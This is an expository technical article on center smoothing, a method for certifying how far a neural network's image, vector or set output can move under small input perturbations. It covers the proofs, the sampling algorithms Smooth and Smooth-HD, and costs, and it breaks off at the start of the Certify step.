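# Center smoothing: certified bounds on how far a network's output can move

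## Certifying networks whose outputs are images, vectors or sets

Center smoothing makes the output of a neural network provably stable when the network returns something richer than a label, such as an image, a list of numbers (a vector) or a box drawn around a face. It builds a second model from the network and, for a given input, computes a limit on how far the second model's output can move when that input is altered slightly. Aounon Kumar and Tom Goldstein, of the University of Maryland, proposed the method in 2021 in a paper first titled *Center Smoothing for Certifiably Robust Vector-Valued Functions*. By the time it appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2021, they had renamed it *Center Smoothing: Certified Robustness for Networks with Structured Outputs* and widened its scope from vectors to sets, images and language.

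Center smoothing grew out of randomized smoothing, an older method that gives a similar guarantee for classifiers. Most of the technique is easier to understand for classifiers first.

### A line that was not in the scan

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberately sought change to a network's input that badly changes the output, though it is so small that a person would not notice it or would think it harmless. The textbook example is a photograph whose label flips from one animal to another. Adversarial perturbations can also affect medical imaging networks whose output is itself an image.

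An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, which software turns into an image. Taking a complete set of measurements would take several hours, so scanners usually collect only part of the set in a few minutes, and neural networks can fill in the rest. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) attacked two such networks, UNet and VarNet. They tried to make each network draw a short white line in the middle of a scan that had no such line. Their program adjusts the raw measurements over 150 small steps, pushing the reconstruction toward the line inside a marked region and toward the original picture everywhere else. It may change each measurement by at most 10⁻⁶ in the data's own units.

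To check that the attack was invisible, they turned the original and altered measurements into pictures without a network and compared each pair by structural similarity, where 1 means identical. The average for brain scans was 1.00. After UNet reconstructed the same pairs, the average fell to 0.68, and scores varied widely between scans. The damage often extended well beyond the inserted line, and some of it looked like folds of brain tissue that did not exist. VarNet scored 0.98 on the same brain data, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the network.

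Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) had already shown this weakness in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*. They drew a small heart onto a brain image, and it faded out of one network's reconstruction as they increased a barely visible perturbation. In their tests, the classical, non-neural methods were unaffected. It is still unclear whether that difference holds in general. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction*, saw no conclusive evidence that neural reconstruction is more sensitive to worst-case perturbations than classical reconstruction.

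### Defenses that survive attacks, and certificates

An empirical defense is one that researchers build, attack, and trust if the attacks fail. Such defenses have a poor record, which *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarizes. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded all ten of the detection methods they examined. Later attacks got around seven of the nine defenses accepted at one 2018 conference, and then broke all thirteen in a further batch published between 2018 and 2020. A failed attack shows only that one particular search found nothing, and the next attacker may search differently.

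A certificate is a proof, computed for a particular input, that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the output by more than a stated amount. It covers future attacks because it does not depend on how an attacker finds the perturbation.

Center smoothing certifies that an output is stable, but a stable output can still be wrong. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input with a constant score of 0.75. Every input receives a certificate, even though the classifier is worthless. An input that an attacker has already tampered with can also receive a certificate.

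### Randomized smoothing for classifiers

Most later work on randomized smoothing builds on the version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). Earlier work had proposed the construction and proved weaker guarantees for it. The method works with any classifier f, the base model, and treats it as a black box. It makes many copies of the input x and adds independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate of every copy, with standard deviation σ, the noise level. It then runs f on all the copies and returns the most frequent label. This whole procedure is the smoothed model.

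The noise is far larger than the perturbations it guards against. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical Euclidean length of about 97 (0.25 times the square root of 150,528), while the perturbations have lengths of around 0.5. Cohen and colleagues describe the large random change as drowning out the small malicious one.

The proof rests on one inequality. Take any yes/no property of the base model's output, for instance "the label is *cat*", and suppose it holds with probability p when the input is x plus noise. Then at any other input x′ within Euclidean distance ε of x, it holds with probability at least

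Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

Here Φ(a) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1.645) is about 0.95. The inverse Φ⁻¹(p) is the value of a for which Φ(a) = p.

To see where the formula comes from, picture the noisy copies of x as a cloud centered on x, and the noisy copies of x′ as an identical cloud a distance ε away. If ε is small compared with σ, the clouds overlap almost entirely, and a property that holds across most of one can hardly fail across most of the other. The exact bound comes from the worst case. Suppose an enemy may choose which points of the input space count as "yes", provided they make up a share p of the first cloud, and wants as few of them as possible in the second. The enemy should pick the points where the first cloud is densest relative to the second. At a point z the logarithm of that ratio of densities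 is

(‖z − x′‖² − ‖z − x‖²) / 2σ²,

and once the squares are multiplied out, the ‖z‖² terms cancel and leave an expression linear in z. The best choice is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary, perpendicular to the line from x to x′. For the "yes" side to hold a share p of the first cloud, the boundary must sit Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from x in the direction of x′. Measured from x′ it is ε/σ standard deviations nearer, and the formula follows.

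If a property holds for 95% of the noisy copies of x, it must hold for at least 87% of the noisy copies of any input within ε = 0.5σ of x, because Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.95) − 0.5) = Φ(1.645 − 0.5) ≈ 0.87. This guaranteed minimum falls to 74% at ε = σ and to 50% at ε = 1.645σ.

A label with more than half of the votes wins, so a smoothed classifier keeps its answer for every perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). This holds for any network architecture and any number of pixels. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because a classifier with a flat boundary could have the same shares, and its answer flips just beyond that distance.

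*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general form of the inequality for any function with values between 0 and 1. When the input moves by ε, Φ⁻¹ of the function's average over the noise changes by at most ε/σ. This limits increases as well as decreases, so a property that holds with probability 50% under the noise at x can hold with probability at most 69% at a distance of σ/2.

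In practice, p has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 fresh ones to put a lower bound on its share, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. If the lower bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains and returns no answer. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their smoothed model was both correct and certified at radius 0.5 for 49% of the test images. Salman and colleagues raised this to 56% by training the base model against attacks on the smoothed one.

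A radius of 0.5 is small. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker can change one value by half its range, or a thousand values by about 4/255 each. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, certified radii are typically smaller than perturbations people cannot see. The method also takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with that many samples takes more than 1,500 GPU hours.

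### Why a vote fails for images

The vote used to certify a classifier fails for the MRI network. Ten thousand noisy copies of a scan produce ten thousand reconstructions, and no two are identical, if only because some pixel differs in a late decimal place. Each reconstruction therefore gets one vote, a share of 0.0001. That is far below one half, so there is no certified radius. This happens even if the reconstructions all look alike to a radiologist, because only identical outputs are counted together.

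Text has the same problem. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) study models that answer questions about images, and they note that counting each different answer as its own class makes smoothing "essentially useless". They fix the vote by having a second language model merge answers with the same meaning. This makes sense when answers fall into groups, but it suits images poorly because similarity doesn't divide them into clear groups. A series of pictures, each barely different from the last, can lead from a healthy knee to a torn one, and any dividing line in the series would be arbitrary.

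Another option is mean smoothing, which returns the average of the noisy outputs. In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate a problem with averaging, using a car waiting to turn at a junction. The car will turn either before the other vehicle passes or afterwards, and the average of the two predicted paths matches neither. Kumar and Goldstein object to the guarantee. The known bound on how far the average can move must hold for every network, including one that jumps from a black image to a white one at a single threshold. For image outputs, the bound therefore grows with the square root of the number of output coordinates.

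### Bounding how far the output moves

It is too much to require that an image stay exactly the same. Kumar and Goldstein require instead that it stay close. Write f̄ for the smoothed model and d for a distance between outputs. The guarantee they want is

d(f̄(x), f̄(x′)) ≤ ε₂ for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε₁.

The user chooses the input radius ε₁, which is the Euclidean length of the largest perturbation that the certificate covers. The method computes the certified output distance ε₂ separately for each input. Because this computation uses random samples, the guarantee holds with high probability. The classifier's guarantee is the special case in which ε₂ is 0 and the distance between two labels is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ.

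For this to mean anything, the outputs need a reasonable notion of distance. The output space is the collection of everything the network could return: all images of a given size, say, or all rectangles within a photograph. A metric on that space assigns a number d(a, b) to each pair of outputs. The number is never negative, it is zero only when a and b are the same, and it does not depend on their order. It must also obey the triangle inequality, d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c), so that a detour through a third output is never shorter than the direct route. (Center smoothing also tolerates some distances that break one of these rules.)

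Euclidean distance is the familiar metric for vectors. For sets, a common choice is the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the intersection's size to the union's size. If a face detector has a certified output distance of 0.2 in this metric, then under any perturbation within the input radius, the old and new boxes share at least 80% of the area they cover together.

A ball is the set of all outputs within distance r of a chosen center z, and it need not look round. Under the Jaccard distance, the ball of radius 0.2 around a rectangle contains every rectangle whose shared area with it is at least 80% of the total area the two cover together.

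The probability bound applies to any yes/no property of the output, so it covers "the output lies in this ball" just as it covered "the label is *cat*". If a ball contains 95% of the reconstructions from noisy copies of one scan, it also contains at least 87% of those from noisy copies of any scan within half a noise level of the first, even though no reconstruction ever occurs twice. Center smoothing outputs the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs.

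## The center of the smallest ball that holds half the outputs

Anyone who runs a smoothed model sees only a finite number of noisy outputs, but the guarantee is easier to prove for an ideal version that uses the exact probabilities.

Write X for the input x plus Gaussian noise, so that f(X) is the base model's random output, and write B(z, r) for the ball of radius r around the output z. In the definition that Kumar and Goldstein give, the half-mass ball at x is the smallest ball for which

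P[f(X) ∈ B(z, r)] ≥ 1/2,

and its center is the ideal smoothed model's output, f̄(x). Its radius is r*(x). If several balls tie for smallest, the model may return any of their centers.

The center may be a point the base model never returns. If 30% of the outputs are the number 1, another 30% are the number 3 and the rest are scattered far away, then f̄(x) is 2. The method's name comes from the "1-center problem with outliers", the problem of finding the smallest ball that covers a given share of a set of points.

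### Why the output moves by at most 2R

Suppose that some ball around the clean output f̄(x), with radius R, holds more than half of the outputs at x and also at every input the attacker could reach:

P[f(X′) ∈ B(f̄(x), R)] > 1/2 for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε₁,

where X′ is x′ plus noise. The main theorem is that d(f̄(x), f̄(x′)) ≤ 2R for all of these x′.

To prove it, fix one x′ and look only at the outputs produced from noisy copies of x′. More than half of them lie in B(f̄(x), R), by assumption. At least half lie in the half-mass ball at x′, which has center f̄(x′) and radius r*(x′). The two shares add up to more than 1, so the balls must overlap, and some output y lies in both. This y is at most R away from f̄(x) and at most r*(x′) away from f̄(x′), so the triangle inequality gives

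d(f̄(x), f̄(x′)) ≤ R + r*(x′).

It remains to show that r*(x′) is no larger than R. By definition, r*(x′) is the smallest radius of any ball that holds at least half of the outputs at x′. The ball B(f̄(x), R) holds more than half of them, so it is one of the candidates, and the smallest candidate cannot be larger. The sum is therefore at most 2R. (The published proof names the outputs at x in this last step where it needs those at x′. The slip is harmless, because the assumption covers x′.)

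The assumption must require more than half of the outputs. Suppose half of the outputs are 0 and half are 10. A ball of radius zero around either number holds exactly half, so f̄ may return 0 at one input and 10 at another. If exactly half were enough, R = 0 would satisfy the assumption and the theorem would be false. With the strict inequality, R has to be at least 10.

The proof makes no assumptions about the network, the number of output coordinates or the shape of the noise. Gaussian noise matters only for finding R, which has to be computed from the outputs at x because a user can't examine the outputs at every x′. By the probability bound for randomized smoothing, if a ball holds more than a fraction Φ(h) of the outputs at x, where h = ε₁/σ is the radius-to-noise ratio, it holds more than half of the outputs at every x′ within the input radius. So R is the radius at which a ball around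 f̄(x) holds more than 69% of the outputs at x for h = 0.5, more than 84% for h = 1, and more than 98% for h = 2.

### Six outputs on a line

Suppose a network returns a single number, and under noise it returns 21, 23, 25, 26 and 26 with equal probability. A ball that holds at least half the outputs must contain three of the five. The three closest together are 25, 26 and 26, so the smallest such ball has radius 0.5 and center 25.5, compared with an average of 24.2 for all five outputs.

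If there is a sixth output, 299, as likely as each of the others, the center stays at 25.5 because three out of six is still half, but the average jumps to 70. If the sixth output were three million, the center would still be 25.5 and the average would be about half a million. The six numbers come from Leroy and Rousseeuw's *A Multiple Regression Technique for Detecting Outliers* (1985). They require a strict majority, four of the six, so their center is 24.5.

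Kumar and Goldstein say this resistance to outliers is why center smoothing works for networks with unbounded outputs. However, an outlier that doesn't move the center can still enlarge the certificate. At h = 0.5, the ball around 25.5 has to hold more than 69% of the outputs. Without the outlier, a radius of 2.5 is enough because the ball holds four of the five outputs, and the certified output distance is 5. With the outlier, the same ball holds only four of six, or 67%, so the radius has to grow to 4.5 and the certified distance to 9.

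At h = 1 the ball must hold 84% of the outputs, and five of the six make up only 83%. The ball must therefore reach 299, and the certified distance becomes 547. A perturbation of length σ can raise the probability of an output from one sixth to 51%, so for some network with exactly these outputs at x, the center jumps to 299. The certificate can ignore outliers only if their combined share is below 1 − Φ(h), which is 31% at h = 0.5, 16% at h = 1 and about 2% at h = 2.

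### How far an average can move

Mean smoothing returns g(x), the average of f(X). The standard bound on how far g(x) can move applies when the outputs are vectors, the distance is Euclidean, and no two outputs are more than some distance D apart.

Draw the arrow from g(x) to g(x′), and record only how far along that direction each output lies. The average of these positions moves by exactly ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖, so it is enough to study a function that returns one number. Its values lie in an interval of length at most D, and after shifting and rescaling they lie between 0 and 1. For such a function, Φ⁻¹ of the average changes by at most ε₁/σ, the general inequality of Salman and colleagues, which *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) restates with no condition on the base model beyond measurability. Since Φ is steepest at zero, the average itself changes most when Φ⁻¹ goes from −ε₁/2σ to +ε₁/2σ. That is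 a change of

Φ(ε₁/2σ) − Φ(−ε₁/2σ) = erf(ε₁ / (2√2σ)).

The error function erf(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls within √2·t of zero. Undoing the rescaling gives

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ D · erf(ε₁ / (2√2σ)).

If no output has a norm above M, D is at most 2M. The erf factor is 0.20 at h = 0.5, 0.38 at h = 1 and 0.68 at h = 2. The number of coordinates matters only through D. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) relies on a similar result for averaged embeddings, the vectors some networks use to represent images.

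Adva Wolf gave a bound of this form in 2019, in a report on medical image reconstruction. Kumar and Goldstein quote it with max‖f‖ + min‖f‖ in place of D, but this sum is too small for some networks. For example, if a network returns −1 on one side of a flat boundary, 1 on the other side and 0 on the boundary, the sum is 1, but the average can move by twice the erf term. The sum is large enough for images with pixel values from 0 to 1, because two images with k values each are at most √k apart and an all-white image has norm √k. For a gray image of 28 by 28 pixels, √k is 28, so at h = 2 the average can move by at most about 19.

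This bound is the same at every input, whereas center smoothing computes a separate one for each, so which is smaller depends on the input. In the earlier example, the network jumps from a black image to a white one at a single threshold. At an input 2σ from the threshold, on the black side, 98% of the noisy copies come out black. The half-mass ball therefore has radius zero, and center smoothing certifies a distance of 0 for every input radius below 2σ. The bound for the average at ε₁ = σ is still 0.38√k.

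At an input exactly on the threshold, center smoothing does much worse. Half of the outputs are black and half are white, and the slightest perturbation can flip the center from one to the other. The certified output distance is 2√k, which is useless because it is twice the largest possible distance between two such images. The average is a mid-gray that changes gradually, and its bound is still 0.38√k. Despite its name, a center-smoothed model can therefore jump, and its certificate is correctly large near a jump.

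### When the outputs have no limit

The standard bound for averages says nothing if outputs can be arbitrarily large. For a network that returns one number, Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, replace the limit on the outputs with a limit C on their variance under noise at the clean input. Rearranged to give a distance, their result is

|g(x′) − g(x)| ≤ √C · √(exp(h²) − 1).

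The change in the average equals the average, over the noisy copies of x, of a product of two factors: f's deviation from its mean, and the ratio of the two noise densities minus 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the product of the two factors' standard deviations. The first standard deviation is at most √C, and the second is exactly √(exp(h²) − 1). Zhang and Frank then tighten the bound by also measuring how steeply the smoothed model changes at x.

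The variance bound can be set against center smoothing's bound for the outputs on the line.

| Equally likely outputs | Center | Center's bound, h = 0.5 | Center's bound, h = 1 | Average | Average's bound, h = 0.5 | Average's bound, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 23, 25, 26, 26 | 25.5 | 5 | 9 | 24.2 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 21, 23, 25, 26, 26, 299 | 25.5 | 9 | 547 | 70 | 55 | 134 |

For the five outputs with no outlier, the average has a much tighter bound than the center of the ball. With the outlier, the center has the tighter bound at h = 0.5. At h = 1, the average's bound is smaller, but neither is very useful.

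The table treats the variance as known, but in practice we have to estimate it from a sample. No finite sample can rule out a very rare, enormous output that would make the true variance far larger, so we again need some assumption about the size of the outputs. Center smoothing needs only the share of outputs that fall inside a ball, which we can bound from a sample however the outputs are distributed.

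Averaging also requires outputs that one can add and divide. A face detector may return a box for most noisy copies of a photograph and no box for the rest, and a box and nothing have no sensible average. The Jaccard distance between them is still defined, and it is 1 because they have no overlap. Center smoothing can handle such outputs because it uses only the distances between them, not their coordinates.

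### Earlier uses of the same center

Rousseeuw (1984) proposed this center in *Least Median of Squares Regression* as a way to summarize data that contain gross errors. For numbers on a line, it is the midpoint of the "shortest half", the shortest interval that covers half of the data. For points in several dimensions, it is the center of the smallest ball that covers half of them.

Rousseeuw measured the center's resistance to bad data by its breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone would have to corrupt to push the estimate arbitrarily far away. This share is 1/n for the average of n numbers, since one bad value is enough, and about 50% for the center of the ball. No method can do better, because beyond 50% nothing distinguishes the good data from the bad. However, the center is less precise than the average. On a line, its random error shrinks with the cube root of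 the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for the average. This did not trouble Rousseeuw, who saw the method mainly as a tool for exploring data.

A related line of work combines several estimates of one unknown quantity. In *Loss Minimization and Parameter Estimation with Heavy Tails*, Hsu and Sabato (2013) split a sample into groups, compute an estimate from each, and choose the estimate that needs the smallest ball around it to hold more than half of the estimates. If more than half of the estimates lie within ε of the truth, the chosen one lies within 3ε. They trace the idea to a 1983 textbook by Nemirovsky and Yudin. In *GROS*, Cholaquidis, Joly and Moreno (2024) proposed the estimator again for general metric spaces. They use the same argument about overlapping balls to get a bound of 2ε when the center can be any point, not just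 one of the estimates.

The closest precursor comes from differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics about a database while revealing almost nothing about any one person in it. The usual method is to add random noise to the statistic, and the less one person's record can change the statistic, the less noise is needed. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2007), in *Smooth sensitivity and sampling in private data analysis*, compute the statistic on many small random samples of the database and publish a noisy version of the "center of attention" of the results, which is the center of the smallest ball that holds slightly more than half of them.

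Changing one record alters only a few of the samples, and so only a few of the results. Because each ball holds more than half of the results by a margin, the balls before and after the change each contain a majority of the unaltered results. The two balls must then overlap, so the center moves by at most the sum of their radii. Kumar and Goldstein's theorem has the same structure, with a perturbed input in place of a changed record. Their contribution was to combine this center with randomized smoothing, whose probability bound limits how many outputs a perturbation can move out of the ball.

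The best center can be very hard to compute in some spaces, so Nissim and colleagues gave a second version of their method that chooses the center from the results themselves and needs only the distances between pairs of them. Kumar and Goldstein use the same shortcut.

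## Finding the center from a finite sample

Kumar and Goldstein estimate the ideal center from a sample of outputs, using an algorithm they call Smooth. Besides the input x and the noise level σ, the user chooses a sample size n, a sampling margin Δ and an allowed failure probability α₁. The defaults are n = 10,000, Δ = 0.05 and α₁ = 0.005. Smooth has four steps:

1. Add noise to n copies of x and run the base model on each.
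2. Choose a center z, and find a radius at which the ball around z holds at least half of the n outputs.
3. Add fresh noise to n new copies of x, run the base model again, and measure the share ρ of the new outputs that lie in the same ball.
4. Return z if ρ is at least 1/2 − Δ + Δ₁, and abstain otherwise. Here Δ₁ is an allowance for sampling error, 0.0173 at the default settings.

With the defaults, at least 46.7% of the new outputs must lie in the ball.

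### Why the exact ball is hard to find

Finding the smallest ball that covers all of the outputs is easy. In Euclidean space it is a quadratic program (Cavaleiro and Alizadeh, 2017, *A branch-and-bound algorithm for the minimum radius k-enclosing ball problem*), which standard software solves quickly. Covering only half is much harder because we don't know which half to cover, and there are about 10³⁰⁰⁸ ways to choose 5,000 outputs from 10,000.

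Shenmaier (2013), in *The smallest k-enclosing ball problem*, proved that finding the smallest ball containing k of a given set of points in Euclidean space is NP-hard if the number of coordinates can grow. Nobody knows of a fast algorithm for this problem, and finding one would also give fast algorithms for a huge family of other problems. The proof starts from the hard problem of finding k nodes in a network that are all linked to each other. It turns the nodes into points so that linked nodes lie slightly closer together than unlinked ones. Then k of the points fit into an especially small ball only if every pair is linked, so a fast way to find the smallest ball would also find the linked group.

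The problem is easier when the number of coordinates is small and fixed. In d dimensions, the smallest ball around a set of points is determined by at most d + 1 points on its surface, so a program can try every group of up to d + 1 points. This is practical on a line or in a plane, but far too slow for an image with 784 pixels.

### The output with the smallest median distance

Kumar and Goldstein accept a ball that may be larger than the smallest one by an approximation factor β. They consider only the sampled outputs as centers. For each output, Smooth computes the distances to all n outputs, including itself, and takes the median. It then chooses the output with the smallest median.

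Suppose the first batch is the six numbers from the earlier example. A ball must hold three of them, so the median here means the third smallest distance.

| Output | Distances to all six outputs, sorted | Third smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0, 2, 4, 5, 5, 278 | 4 |
| 23 | 0, 2, 2, 3, 3, 276 | 2 |
| 25 | 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 274 | 1 |
| 26 | 0, 0, 1, 3, 5, 273 | 1 |
| 26 | 0, 0, 1, 3, 5, 273 | 1 |
| 299 | 0, 273, 273, 274, 276, 278 | 273 |

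The outputs 25 and 26 tie, and Smooth may return either. The ball centered at either output has radius 1, twice the radius of the smallest possible ball, which has center 25.5 and radius 0.5.

It can never be worse than that. Let r be the radius of the smallest ball that holds at least half of the sample, let c be its center, and pick any sampled output y inside it. For every other output y′ in the ball, the triangle inequality gives

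d(y, y′) ≤ d(y, c) + d(c, y′) ≤ r + r = 2r.

A ball of radius 2r around y therefore holds at least half of the sample, so the median distance from y is at most 2r. Smooth returns the point with the smallest median distance, so that distance is also at most 2r. This proves β = 2 for every metric.

### Why Smooth needs a second batch

The chosen ball holds half of the first batch by construction, but this overstates the share of outputs it would hold in general. For example, if we draw three numbers at random between 0 and 1, the shortest interval that holds two of them has an average length of 1/8. That interval holds two thirds of the sample but would catch only 12.5% of new draws on average, because we chose it to fit two numbers that happened to fall close together.

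With 10,000 outputs the effect is much smaller, but a proof still has to allow for it. Smooth does so by testing the ball on outputs that were not used to choose it. For the same reason, Cohen and colleagues use two separate samples for classifiers.

The size of the allowance comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Fix a ball, and suppose it holds a share p of the outputs in the long run. The share in n independent draws then exceeds p by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²), and the same limit applies to falling short by more than t. Smooth uses the inequality twice and allows each use a failure probability of α₁/2. Setting exp(−2nΔ₁²) = α₁/2 gives

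Δ₁ = √(ln(2/α₁) / 2n).

For n = 10,000 and α₁ = 0.005, this is √(5.99/20,000) = 0.0173. Four times as many samples would halve it.

One use of the inequality is to bound the ball's radius. With probability at least 1 − α₁/2, at least half of the first batch lies inside the smallest ball that contains a random output with probability at least 1/2 + Δ₁. The smallest ball containing at least half of the batch is then no larger than this one, and the ball that Smooth chooses has at most β times the radius.

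The other use gives a lower bound on the long-run share inside the chosen ball. If a share ρ of the second batch lies inside the ball, the long-run share is at least ρ − Δ₁, again with probability at least 1 − α₁/2. Smooth returns the center only if ρ − Δ₁ is at least 1/2 − Δ and Δ₁ is at most Δ. The second condition ensures that the bound on the radius holds with Δ in place of Δ₁.

Six outputs are far too few. Δ₁ would be 0.71, above the maximum allowed margin of 0.5, so Smooth would always abstain. For Δ = 0.05, Smooth needs at least 1,199 outputs per batch, and it would still abstain often at that size.

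### How often it abstains

At the default settings, abstentions should be rare. If the chosen ball holds half of the outputs, its share of a fresh batch of 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so a share below 46.7% would be more than six standard deviations low. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) used these settings for networks that predict the forces on the atoms of a molecule, and the smoothed model never abstained.

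A smaller sample makes the test harder to pass. With n = 2,000, Δ₁ rises to 0.0387, so for Δ = 0.05 the new share must be at least 48.9%. A ball that truly holds half would fail about 16% of the time. Kumar and Goldstein use n = 2,000 for an image generator and give the margin as Δ = 0.8. This must be a misprint, since Δ can't exceed 0.5, and 0.08 would make sense.

A larger Δ prevents abstentions, but it also increases the certified output distance, because the ball used for the certificate must contain more of the outputs. Kumar and Goldstein therefore set Δ as low as they can without abstaining too often.

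### From 2R to 3R

The ideal center moves by at most 2R. The proof for the sampled center follows the same steps, with Δ accounting for the sampling errors and β for the error in choosing the ball.

Write f̂(x) for the center that Smooth returns at x, and r_Δ(x) for the radius of the smallest ball that holds at least 1/2 + Δ of the outputs at x. Suppose the ball of radius R around f̂(x) holds more than 1/2 + Δ of the outputs at every input x′ within the input radius. (Finding such an R is the job of a separate certification step.)

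Now run Smooth at one such x′. Unless one of the two sampling bounds fails, a ball around f̂(x′) with radius at most β·r_Δ(x′) holds at least 1/2 − Δ of the outputs at x′. As in the earlier proof, the two balls must overlap, so

d(f̂(x), f̂(x′)) ≤ R + β·r_Δ(x′).

Again, the smallest ball at x′ can't be larger than the ball around f̂(x), so r_Δ(x′) ≤ R and the center moves by at most (1 + β)R, which is 3R when β = 2.

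The factor β applies to the ball at x′, the input the attacker chooses, so a lucky choice of center at the clean input doesn't remove it. Cavaleiro and Alizadeh give a simple way to check how close a ball is to the smallest possible. If a ball of radius r holds k outputs, then all k(k − 1)/2 distances between them are at most 2r, so r is at least half the k(k − 1)/2-th smallest distance in the whole sample. For the six numbers, k is 3 and the three smallest distances are 0, 1 and 1, so no ball with a radius below 0.5 can hold three of them. Smooth has already computed all the distances, so this check takes almost no extra computation. But even if it showed that the ball at x was the smallest possible, the certificate would still be 3R, because the ball at x′ might not be.

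Lowering the certificate requires an algorithm with a smaller β at every input. For Euclidean outputs, Shenmaier's algorithm comes within a factor 1 + ε of the smallest ball, for any chosen ε, in time proportional to n^(1/ε² + 1) times the number of coordinates. For ε = 1, the time grows as n², about the same as for the median method. For ε = 0.5, it grows as n⁵, which is 10²⁰ for 10,000 outputs, and the certificate would fall only from 3R to 2.5R. Kumar and Goldstein mention that a better factor is possible for Euclidean outputs but use β = 2 in their experiments.

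If there are only a few possible outputs, a program can try each of them as the center, including any that didn't occur in the sample. It then finds the smallest ball exactly, so β is 1 and the bound is 2R again.

### Thirty candidates for large outputs

For large images, comparing every output with every other takes too much memory and time. Smooth has to keep all the outputs in memory until it has compared them. For 10,000 color images of 128 by 128 pixels, that means storing about 490 million numbers and comparing about 50 million pairs.

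In an appendix, Kumar and Goldstein give a version called Smooth-HD, which first draws about 30 outputs as candidate centers. It then draws the n outputs in small batches, records their distances to the candidates, and discards each batch before drawing the next. Finally, it chooses the candidate with the smallest median distance and tests it on fresh outputs as before. For n = 10,000, this requires computing 300,000 distances, but only the candidates and one batch of outputs are in memory at any time.

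Thirty candidates are enough because only one of them has to lie inside the smallest ball that holds at least 1/2 + Δ₁ of the outputs. Each candidate has a better than even chance of lying inside it, so the chance that all 30 fall outside is below 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. A candidate inside the ball is within two radii of everything else in it, so its median distance is at most twice the radius and β is still 2.

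Kumar and Goldstein leave this one-in-a-billion chance out of their theorem because it is negligible next to α₁, which is 1 in 200. With only ten candidates, though, it could be as high as 1 in 1,000 and would have to be included.

### Running time

By default, the smoothed model runs the base model 20,000 times for every answer, and another million times if the user asks for a certificate. Kumar and Goldstein report that both steps together take one to three minutes per input on a single NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card released in 2018.

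Running time depends on how long each sample takes as well as on the number of samples. The image generator also took about three minutes per input, even with 2,000 outputs for each batch of Smooth-HD and only 10,000 for the certificate. Each of those samples requires generating an image and then using a second network to compare it with the candidates.

Smaller base models are faster. Schuchardt and colleagues needed 10.5 hours on an older graphics card to certify 1,000 arrangements of a molecule, or about 38 seconds each, with 10,000 samples for each of the three stages. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) combined center smoothing with a smoothed classifier to check whether similar faces receive the same label. The whole procedure took up to six seconds per image, and center smoothing was the slowest part.

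All of these times come from hardware that is several generations old. Faster GPUs shorten them, but running a smoothed model still takes thousands of times as much computation as running its base model once.

### Two runs can return different centers

Smooth returns one of the outputs it has sampled, so its answer is random. For images, two runs on the same input will almost never return the same picture. The two pictures will usually be similar, but this isn't guaranteed.

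Suppose the base model returns image A for half of the noisy copies and a very different image B for the other half. If the first batch happens to contain a small majority of outputs equal to A, say 5,020, then A has a median distance of zero and Smooth chooses it. The second batch will almost certainly contain enough outputs equal to A to pass the test. On the next run, B may have the small majority, and Smooth would then return B without indicating that its answer had changed.

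Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make a smoothed classifier abstain at a high rate by splitting the votes almost evenly between two labels. Center smoothing doesn't abstain on such a tie, because a ball that holds just under half of the outputs still passes.

The certificate's bound of 3R holds for every x′ within the input radius, including x itself, so it also limits how far apart the outputs of two runs on the same input can be. In the example with two images, R is at least the distance from A to B.

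However, the failure probability α₁ applies separately to each run at a perturbed input. An attacker who can query the smoothed model thousands of times gets thousands of chances at a bad draw, although Hoeffding's inequality usually overstates how likely one is. Fixing the random seed would make the answers repeatable, but an attacker who knew the seed could choose a perturbation to suit the noise, which would violate the proof's assumption that the noise is independent of the input.

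## Computing the certified distance

The center that Smooth returns moves by at most (1 + β)R, provided the ball of radius R around it holds more than 1/2 + Δ of the outputs at every input the attacker could reach. Kumar and Goldstein find such an R with a second algorithm, Certify, which runs the base model only on noisy copies of the clean input x. The user chooses the input radius ε₁, a sample size m and a second failure probability α₂. The defaults are m = 1,000,000 and α₂ = 0.005. Once Smooth has returned a center z, Certify has five steps:

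1. Add fresh noise to m new copies of x, run the base model on each, and record the distance from each output to z.
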